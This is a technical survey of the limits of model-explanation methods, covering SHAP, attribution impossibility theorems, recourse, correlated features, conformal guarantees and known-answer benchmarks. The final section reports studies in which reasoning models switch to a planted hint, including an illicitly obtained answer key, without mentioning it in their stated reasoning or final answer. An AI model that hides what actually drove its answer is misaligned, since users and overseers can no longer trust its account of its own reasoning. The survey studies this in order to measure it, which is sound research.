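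| Model | Output at 0.1 | Average output | Attribution | Slope at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.100 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| −x − 0.62x² | −0.106 | −0.207 | 0.10 | −1.12 |
| x + 0.31x² | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.00 | 1.06 |

The first two models get the same attribution, but raising x raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The third gets an attribution of zero, although its output responds to x about as strongly as the first model's does. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

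The general proof works the same way. Completeness makes the attribution depend on the average output over the reference, which includes cases far from the one being explained. If we change the model only far from that case, the average changes, and so does the attribution. Any behaviour near the case is therefore compatible with any attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a feature that acts alone must get the same attribution as in a one-feature model.

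Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on guessing. The user has to decide between two possible behaviours, say "rising" and "falling", from the attribution alone. Specificity is the chance that she correctly answers "rising" when the output rises, and sensitivity is the chance that she correctly answers "falling" when it falls, each measured on the model that is worst for her. Then

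specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing by coin flip scores ½ on both measures, and always answering "falling" scores 0 on one and 1 on the other. Both strategies reach the limit without using the attribution.

The theorem applies when the feature can vary around the case, some of the reference lies outside the range of variation that interests the user, and the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and attributions describe linear models correctly. The theorem also does not cover the lender's original formula, because a yes-or-no factor has no nearby values. Nor does it apply to the gradient, which needs no reference and gives the correct answer as long as the change is small enough.

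Bilodeau and colleagues have two answers to the objection that the proof relies on the worst possible model, which training may never produce. The first is a result about averages. Take models of the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the case x = 1 against a reference with mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a exceeds 0.5. The attribution is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a exceeds 2.5. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30% of draws. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time for families of this kind, which are far too simple for the main theorem to cover.

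Their second answer is an experiment, in which they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets: five tables (including one of credit approvals) and three collections of small images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the case) did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than chance on images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, at least for these two tasks.

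The researchers found the right answers by changing the feature and running the network again, and they recommend that users do the same. They prove that enough direct queries will detect any effect above a chosen size, if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output. About 20,000 runs detect an effect of the chosen size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together. Our refused applicant would need only four queries, one for each factor, to learn which single change would get her approved.

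The theorem does not apply to other uses of attributions, such as dividing the applicant's 9.5-point gap among her four factors. It also assumes that the user has the attribution for only one case. In the one-feature example, moving the case from x = 0.1 to x = 0.2 raises the first model's attribution to 0.2 and lowers the second's to about −0.02, which reveals the two slopes. But computing the second attribution requires running the model again, so it is a roundabout way of querying the model directly. In a model with interactions, a change in another feature could also have changed the attribution.

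### Recourse and robustness

Direct queries can find a change that would reverse a decision, but the resulting advice may differ sharply between two almost identical people. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that this is sometimes unavoidable. In the paper, an attribution provides recourse if changing the features in the direction it indicates leads to an acceptable outcome, within a distance the person can manage. It is robust if it is continuous, so that a tiny change to the case never changes the explanation abruptly. For any measure of success that depends only on the model's outputs, and that a person could fail to meet at first but meet after a change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution both provides recourse and is robust.

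Their running example came from van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. A website accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let x be the brightness of the background minus that of the person. Suppose that the site accepts the photo when x² is at least 0.25, that is, when x is at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, and that the user can change x by up to 0.6.

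If x is 0.3, only a lighter background will work, so the attribution must be positive. If x is −0.3, only a darker one will work, so it must be negative. Between −0.1 and 0.1, either will work. A continuous attribution that is negative on one side of this range and positive on the other must equal zero somewhere inside it. At that point, the attribution doesn't show the user which way to change the background, even though either change would work. The full proof uses a similar model for each measure of success, placed along a line in a space with more features.

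Existing methods lack either guaranteed continuity or guaranteed recourse. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are always continuous in the paper's setting, so they must fail to provide recourse on some models. For one rejected portrait, both methods, along with LIME and SHAP, produced flat maps, and following any of these maps would have left the contrast unchanged. Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it exists, but they can change abruptly between similar inputs. Someone whose background is slightly lighter than her face would be told to lighten the background, while someone whose background is slightly darker would be told to darken it.

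An explanation method can have both properties if the accepted cases form a convex region, meaning that every case on a straight line between two accepted cases is also accepted. The nearest accepted case is then unique, and it shifts smoothly as the person's own case changes. A linear scoring rule meets this condition, but the photo checker does not because its accepted cases lie in two separate pieces. For people who can change only one feature, Fokkema and colleagues work out exactly which models allow both properties. Roughly, these are the models in which everyone who needs a change can be assigned "up" or "down" so that the two groups never touch.

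Exact ties are rare because they occupy no volume in the space of cases, but there are people close to either side of every tie. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict. They also suggest reporting the whole set of directions that would work, which makes robustness easier to achieve because an explanation no longer has to switch between options.

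### Shapley values and irrelevant features

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examine whether a feature should get any weight at all. They start with sets of features that are enough to fix a decision, whatever values the other features take, and keep only the minimal sets, from which no feature can be dropped. A feature is relevant to the decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

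One of their examples can be adapted to lending. Suppose a lender approves returning customers who have paid on time and new customers who have a guarantor, and refuses everyone else. A returning customer who has paid late applies with a guarantor, and the lender refuses her. Her being a returning customer and having paid late are together enough to guarantee the refusal, and these two facts form the only minimal set that does so, so the guarantor is irrelevant.

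The Shapley values here use all eight possible applicants, weighted equally, as the reference. The lender approves half of them. If the guarantor is added first, the average approval rate rises from ½ to ¾. If it is added after the late payment but before the customer's returning status, the rate rises from ¼ to ½. These cases make up three of the six orders, and in the other three the guarantor changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore (3 × ¼)/6 = ⅛, although it is irrelevant. Conversely, for a returning customer who has paid on time and has a guarantor, returning status gets a Shapley value of exactly 0, even though returning status and prompt payment are together enough for approval.

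To see how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one of the function's 16 cases, but these misrankings affected at most about a tenth of the roughly one million cases across all functions. Few of these functions resemble anything a company would deploy. The researchers also tested decision trees trained on six public datasets, where the share of cases with a misranking ranged from 3% to 59%.

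One objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that the mismatch is too large for this to explain it, because a feature with no role in any explanation can get the largest value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that the method's early proponents promised a contribution of zero for any feature without influence. But the guarantor in the lending example has some influence. If the refused customer had been new, the guarantor would have got her approved, and the guarantor's Shapley value of ⅛ reflects that. The formal condition behind the promise applies only to a feature that never changes the average, whichever other features are present. Shapley values satisfy this condition, though the example shows that people can easily misread it.

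The result also depends on the reference. If the lender compared the refused customer with a returning customer who had paid on time and had no guarantor, the late payment would get the whole difference and the guarantor would get zero. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) similarly now attribute the failures to the value function v, which assigns an output to each set of features, rather than to Shapley values as such. For example, if v(S) is 1 when the features in S are enough to fix the decision and 0 otherwise, returning status and late payment get ½ each and the guarantor gets 0. They propose several new value functions, some of which avoid all the known failures. Checking whether a set of features fixes a decision can be very hard for a complex model, but they identify some kinds of classifier for which the new scores are practical to compute.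 *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) finds similar failures in models that predict quantities, including models whose output cannot change abruptly, so switching to such a model does not avoid the problem.

Christoph Molnar argues in his newsletter, Mindful Modeler, that findings like these should guide research but shouldn't stop anyone from using the methods (*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*). He judges explanation methods by whether they do more good than harm. In his experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model. He also points out that SHAP values behave as expected on simple models. For a linear model, each SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's value, minus the feature's average effect. For an additive model, a plot of the SHAP values over many cases traces the fitted curve.

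He concedes that his experience is anecdotal and that the net benefit is hard to measure without a representative sample of real applications. His test seems right for a developer who can compare several methods and rerun the model, but it is less reassuring for a refused applicant. He knew at once that something was wrong because the fuse in his house had blown, but an applicant who acts on an attribution with the wrong sign gets no such signal.

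### Correlated features and equally good models

Developers often get different feature rankings when they retrain a model on the same data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study rankings by global importance, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP values. They call a ranking faithful if it matches the order of importance in the model it explains, and stable if it is the same for every model that training could have produced. A ranking is complete if it orders every pair of features, which is a different property from the completeness of attributions that sum to a total.

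The theorem assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. Income and debt-to-income ratio are a typical pair. If a boosted-tree model splits on income early, little remains for the ratio to explain, but with a different random seed the model may split on the ratio first.

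The proof is short. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the model that relies more on the ratio, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues verified this argument in the proof checker Lean. The argument is quite different from the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Shapley values have both properties, which is why that theorem applies to them.

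The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption, because once two models disagree about a pair of features, no single ranking can match both. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often retrained models disagree. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 swapped places in more than 10% of the models. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

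A dataset counts as unstable if a single pair of features swaps places, even if both are unimportant. Datasets with more features have many more pairs, which helps explain why 40 of the 43 datasets with at least 20 features were unstable, compared with 12 of the 34 smaller ones. Most of the datasets come from a benchmark collection, so they may not represent the tables that companies use. When the researchers changed the size and number of the trees on eight of the datasets, between 50% and 75% of those eight were unstable. The survey shows that disagreement is common, but it doesn't show that 68% of published rankings are wrong.

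Correlated features are more likely to swap places in a ranking when they are almost equally important. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of the size of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and almost equal importance, and they swapped places in 48% of comparisons. In data on 32,581 loans from the company Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated but none was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Training without any randomness also prevents swaps between models trained on the same data. With random sampling of rows and columns switched off, 50 boosted-tree models with different seeds were identical. A different sample of borrowers could still change the ranking.

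**Averaging over models.** Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness and allowing ties. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds, computes each feature's importance in every model, and averages the results. If two features are interchangeable, each leads in about half the models, so their averages converge and the ranking reports a tie. If one feature is slightly more important, the average eventually shows it. For at most a 5% chance of the wrong order, M must be at least

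2.71 × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the difference between the two features' average importance and σ is how much that difference typically varies from one model to the next. Twenty-five models are often enough. For the two measures of cell nuclei, Δ is only about 0.15 of σ, so the formula requires about 120, and with 25 models the pair still swapped in about 30% of comparisons.

An average over many models describes what training tends to produce, but a lender deploys one fixed model. If that model relies more on income than on the ratio, an explanation that ranks income first is true, even if next month's model would reverse the order. The average can also be false as a description of the model in use. Lasso, a form of linear regression, tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. If the deployed version kept income and dropped the ratio, the two could still tie in an average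 over retrained versions, and the lender would be telling applicants that the ratio counted when the model didn't use it. Caraker and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining one model from explaining a class of models. For debugging a deployed model, they suggest reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, next to the average.

Whether the ranking changes on retraining matters more when someone draws conclusions beyond a single model. A risk manager who reads the ranking as evidence that income drives defaults needs it to stay the same when the model is retrained with a new random seed. So does an auditor who wants findings about this year's model to hold for next year's. The applicant could also object that chance determined which reason she got, even if that reason is true of the model that refused her. In a simulated lending system, 43% of refused applicants would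 have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 models trained on the same task.

### Guarantees for individuals

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over cases. If a hospital's prediction sets contain the true answer for 95% of patients in nine-tenths of its population and for only 45% in the remaining tenth, the overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. A patient in that remaining tenth would be badly served and could not tell this from the guarantee.

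*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) discusses whether the guarantee could hold for each patient separately. In its example, a doctor predicts a range for how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The paper restates an earlier theorem about methods that guarantee, say, a 90% chance that the range contains the true value, for every set of patient characteristics and every possible population. If the characteristics include a continuous measurement, the average width of the range must be infinite for almost every patient.

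The reason is that no past patient had exactly the same measurements as the new one. However much data the hospital has, it cannot rule out that patients with her exact measurements respond differently from patients with similar ones. A method that must succeed in every possible population has to allow for this, so its ranges become too wide to use. The theorem no longer applies if the hospital assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes. Methods can then approach individual guarantees as the data grow, but those guarantees depend on the assumption being true.

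Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee, 90% success in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A hospital could achieve this crudely by producing 99% ranges for everyone, though these could be very wide. If the ranges fail for at most 1% of all patients, they fail for at most 10% of any such group, even if every failure falls within it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, because the groups can be any collection of patients, including those who have nothing in common.

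Restricting the groups, for example to named age bands or to patients within a certain distance of each other, makes useful guarantees possible. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) reviews several such compromises and adds another. Its method limits an average of the failure rates in different neighbourhoods that gives more weight to high rates. In the main version, this is the square root of the average squared rate. The hospital's failure rates of 5% and 55% have an ordinary average of 10%, but this measure puts them at about 18%, so a limit of 10% would rule them out. The guarantee is exact for a finite amount of data and needs no assumption about the shape of the population, but it still allows a high failure rate in a small enough neighbourhood.

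The impossibility theorem does not apply to the lender's four factors, because they can combine in only sixteen ways and the same combination can recur many times. Setting a separate threshold for each combination would still not help our applicant, because no past borrower had all four factors.

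## Known-answer tests on tabular and image models

Researchers use known-answer tests to measure the accuracy of explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, because impossibility theorems don't show how well a method would describe a particular model, such as a bank's credit model. They decide which features matter, generate data to match, train or build a model, and score the explanation method on how closely it reproduces the answer they set in advance.

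The answer key can record which features are related to the outcome in the data, or which features the model uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* bases its key on the model's behaviour, even where the model relies on a coincidence in the data. Many other tests base the key on the data, because the researcher who wrote the data generator already knows the relationships in it. The choice hardly matters if the model has learned exactly the relationship that the researcher built in. Otherwise, an explanation method can describe the model perfectly and still fail a test whose key comes from the data.

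People who use explanations often want to learn about the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, and 42% of them drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. The researchers then simulated outcomes that were simple weighted sums of the features. SHAP and LIME often failed to recover even the direction of a feature's effect, although the features were independent and the models predicted well.

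SHAP values can have a misleading sign because SHAP compares each feature's value with its average. If 5% of borrowers have a delinquency, which adds 3 to the log-odds, a borrower without one gets a SHAP value of 3 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.15. The minus sign means that having no delinquency lowers this borrower's predicted risk, but a reader could take it to mean that delinquencies lower the risk. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing the SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average, which here gives back the 3.

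### The Bank of England simulation

Cickovic and Serafino, two members of the Bank of England's staff, ran a larger simulation and described it in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank's staff blog. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one and correlated in the other, though mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and the weights gave the true ranking of the features.

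They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each dataset, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They measured how well each ranking agreed with the true one for the top ten features, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. They repeated the exercise 500 times.

With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for every method. This is better than Ragodos and colleagues' result, probably because a ranking ignores the signs of the attributions. With correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

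The explanation methods may not have been at fault. If monthly repayments drive defaults and loan size is only correlated with repayments, a random forest may still split on loan size and make much the same predictions. An explanation that ranks loan size first is then right about the forest, but the simulation counts it as an error. The theorem on correlated features concerns the same kind of substitution. Cickovic and Serafino do not report checking what their fitted models had learned.

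The linear regression can provide that check. For a linear model, permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP with independent filling all depend on a feature's coefficient and how widely the feature varies, but not on its correlation with other features. With 50,000 rows, the regression should normally recover the true weights closely. A poor score for the regression would therefore point to badly estimated coefficients, features that vary by different amounts, or the software's settings.

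The simulation is good evidence against using these rankings to learn what causes defaults. Cickovic and Serafino also conclude that correlation hides what drives a model's behaviour, but their answer key cannot establish this. Their practical advice is sound whether or not that conclusion is true. They recommend sorting correlated features into meaningful groups, explaining the groups, and testing how the output responds to "what if" changes in the inputs.

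### Suppressor variables

A feature that is unrelated to the outcome can still improve a model's predictions, as age did in the blood-pressure model. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which sex is the suppressor variable. The disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker for it differs between them.

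Some made-up numbers show what attribution methods do with it. Let illness add 1 to the marker and being male add another 1:

marker = ill + male

Half the patients are ill and half are men. A marker of 1 could come from an ill woman or a healthy man, so the marker alone cannot settle the diagnosis. The model

score = marker − male

is right every time. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a reader who goes by their size will think that sex matters as much as the marker. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same pair of weights to illustrate the problem.

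An ill woman has a marker of 1 and a score of 1, while the average score is 0.5. With independent filling, her marker gets a Shapley value of 0 because it equals the average marker, and her sex gets the entire 0.5 difference. Conditional filling gives each feature 0.25. A doctor could easily conclude from either explanation that women are more prone to the disease.

Haufe and colleagues argue that attributions should, at a minimum, give a feature weight only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations all violate this condition. Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts cannot straightforwardly use such attributions to validate or reject a model or one of its decisions. A doctor who knows that sex is irrelevant to a disease might reject a perfect model because it gives weight to sex. Similarly,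 a large weight on a protected attribute such as race does not necessarily mean that the model penalises a group, since the model may be removing that attribute's influence from another feature.

The model does use the sex recorded on the form. If a clerk records the ill woman as a man, her score falls from 1 to 0, and an engineer looking for the cause of the wrong diagnosis needs an explanation that names that field. Haufe and colleagues question what "use" means here. If she really were a man, her marker would be 2 and her score would still be 1, so the score depends on her recorded sex but not on her actual sex. The weight on sex can therefore help the engineer find the error in the form, but it cannot answer a doctor's question about the patient.

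The proposed condition would also deny weight to features that matter only in combination. Suppose a transplant fails whenever the donor and the recipient have different tissue types, and two types are equally common. Knowing only one person's type doesn't help predict the outcome, so the condition would deny weight to both features, although together they determine it. A test that looks at one feature at a time would wrongly count both as noise. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general point that features can be informative together even when none is informative alone.

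To measure how often methods credit suppressors, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 tiny images, each 8 by 8 pixels. An image's class affected the upper-left and lower-left corners, while a distracting pattern unrelated to the class affected the upper-left and upper-right corners. A good linear classifier uses the upper right to remove the distracting pattern from the upper left. The researchers scored each method on whether it ranked class-related pixels above the rest, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, and SHAP did moderately well. The best methods came close to 1, and one of them measures how each pixel varies with the classifier's output. In the blood-marker example, that method would give sex a weight of zero because sex and the score are unrelated.

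The methods that scored best measure association, which Wilming and colleagues also used to define the correct answers. If they had used the classifier's own weights instead, a method would have lost points for ignoring the upper-right corner.

### Hand-built models and synthetic benchmarks

Researchers know what a model computes if they set its parameters themselves. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour, and ran common attribution methods on 1,000 cases per network. Nearly every method was exact on a plain weighted sum, but their accuracy differed when one feature could cancel another, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In the cancellation test, the gradient-based methods had an average squared error of 0.175, because the cancellation drives the gradients inside the network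 to zero. Shapley values estimated by sampling had an error of 0.055, while Kernel SHAP had an error of 0.470. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the gap between them presumably comes from approximation.

The same benchmark exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class and so cannot affect the prediction. DeepLIFT, a method that compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a reference input, should assign them zero importance, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues applied the method to the scores before their conversion to probabilities and added a normalisation step that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend.

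Researchers who build a model by hand still make some choices in defining the correct explanations. Lee and colleagues derived theirs by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, so a method that divides the credit for an interaction differently can score lower without being wrong about the network.

Two benchmarks from 2026 test explanation methods on trained networks. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* covers nine methods. Its answer key is derived from the trained model by changing one part of the input and recording how the output changes. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposes a method that filters out gradient directions that matter little across the training set, and compares it with four others. The answer key in that benchmark comes from the formula that generated the data. The scores below can be compared only within a row.

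| Test | Measure | Best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, cancelling features | Squared error (0 is perfect) | Sampled Shapley values, 0.055 | Kernel SHAP, 0.470 |
| Lee and colleagues, interacting features | Squared error (0 is perfect) | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient × input, 0.000 | Kernel SHAP, 0.128 |
| *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework*, table | Similarity (1 is perfect) | Gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |
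| *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework*, time series | Similarity (1 is perfect) | RISE, which masks random stretches, 0.52 | Kernel SHAP, 0.007 |
| Katakam, linear task | Rank agreement (1 is perfect) | AGOP-IxG, 0.71 | Gradient × input, 0.52 |
| Katakam, interaction task | Rank agreement (1 is perfect) | AGOP-IxG, 0.53 | LIME, 0.23 |

No method scores best on every test, and even on one task the ranking can depend on the measure. When the models had to recognise birds from their silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity score, 0.29, but the highest score, 0.93, for ranking relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones.

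The gradient's score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the answer key for the tabular task was almost the definition of a gradient: the change in output when one feature fell by a hundredth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients scored lower because they measure the effect of moving the whole distance from a reference.

Katakam tried to address the gap between data and model by leaving out cases that the network misclassified, since it may have used other features there. This does not go far enough, because the labels in the two nonlinear tasks contained random noise and the networks still fitted every training case. They had probably memorised some of that noise through features that were supposed to be irrelevant. In one of these tasks, SHAP assigned 41% of its attribution to the 15 irrelevant features out of 20, and some of that may accurately describe an overfitted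 network.

### Planted cues in images

Developers of image models often use heatmaps to look for shortcuts, such as reliance on a printed label in an X-ray. Researchers test whether heatmaps reveal shortcuts by planting one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals. Heatmaps from 15 methods emphasised the background. On a scale where 1 means identical images, their similarity to a reference heatmap based on the background alone ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. Against a stricter reference that gave the animal no weight, two methods scored below 0.1 and the rest between 0.44 and 0.70.

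That experiment lacked a comparison with a network that ignores the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included one in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on a cue only if adding the cue switched more than 85% of other images to the cue's class, and as normal if every cue switched fewer than 10%.

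In the hand X-rays, heatmaps for the networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to the correct answer. But heatmaps for normal networks also highlighted the tag, scoring 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to an answer that was wrong for them. All the methods struggled with the blur. The researchers also found that the methods could not reliably alert an engineer who does not know about the cue and inspects only images without it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed this using a different scoring method, and argued that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

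The false alarms now look like the more serious problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Only the networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their score for how reliably they ranked dogs above cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

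The heatmaps barely reflected this. In all three groups, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information about the network, produced similar pictures. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high values, several methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, although the image was unchanged.

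Not all of this counts against the methods. The accuracy of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when one appeared, so the mark did affect their outputs, and some attribution to it was right. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the attributions, which might have shown whether the watermark counted towards "dog". The comparison between informative and uninformative watermarks is stronger evidence against the methods. Networks trained on uninformative watermarks were almost equally accurate with and without them, yet a developer looking at their heatmaps would have suspected a shortcut.

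Other planted cues have given better results. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds and trained small convolutional networks to recognise the shapes. When the backgrounds were uninformative, 94% to 96% of the attribution fell on the shape. When certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds, the figure dropped to between 50% and 53%, as it should if the networks relied on the background. For vision transformers, another type of image network, the figure was only 68% to 71% even with uninformative backgrounds. These were trained networks, so the lower figure could reflect either the transformers' use of the background or errors in the attributions.

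Looking for patterns across many explanations may also help. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five cues in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The software clearly identified three of these and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that had learned no shortcut.

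### From test models to deployed models

A failure in a known-answer test is more informative than a success. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that a heatmap highlights a tag only when the network relies on it, but a high score supports a method only for models and data like those in the test. Lee and colleagues accept that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. Their tabular networks had ten or twenty inputs, whereas a lender's model may have hundreds, many of them correlated. A planted watermark is a single visible object in a known place, but real shortcuts can be spread across an image, as the blur was, or be something no researcher has thought to plant.

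A lender could narrow the gap by copying its own records, adding an invented column that predicts default, and retraining the model on the copy. It could then confirm that the new model relies on the column and check whether its explanation software ranks the column highly. This would test the software on realistic data, but not on the model that refused our applicant. A strong invented predictor would also change how much the model relied on the other columns.

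## Known-answer tests on language models

Researchers can plant a known cause of a language model's output in the question, the model's parameters or the training text, much as a lender could add an invented column to its records.

### Hints in the question

Suppose the lender uses a language model to assess applications, and someone adds the line "The branch manager would refuse this one" to a file. If the model approves the applicant without the line and refuses her with it, the line caused the refusal. A researcher can then check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the manager.

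Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They added biasing cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. They found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a larger study with the same basic design.

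A model that mentioned every hint would score perfectly on this measure, even if many of the hints had no effect. Chua and Evans (2025) checked for this in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*. R1 mentioned one hint more often than the others, doing so in 59% of the answers that the hint had changed, compared with 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. Of R1's answers that mentioned this hint, 63% had been changed by it.

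Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer. Models switched 10,276 times with the five hints that added text. Some of those answers might have changed after any small edit to the question, and adding an irrelevant sentence as a control would have shown how many.

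Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relationship with model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. This is not evidence that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints, because Young's hints were more explicit and the criteria for acknowledgement may have been broader.

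The results also depend heavily on who judges the reasoning. Young used two methods:

| Hint | Acknowledged, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and then a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
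| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword method passes any reasoning that contains a phrase such as "the professor said", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. This probably explains the large gap between the two methods on the professor hint, since reasoning can mention his opinion without giving it as a reason for the answer. The method also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first by keywords, with 98.9%, and seventh with Claude as judge, with 68.3%.

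Keyword counts found mentions of a hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room to acknowledge a hint. Whatever the cause, an applicant who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the branch manager.

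### Omission and misreporting

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that leaving out a hint is not the same as misreporting the reasoning. Written reasoning condenses a computation spread across many parts of a network, so it has to leave things out. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, up to 60% of the answers changed in some settings, so the answers had depended on it.

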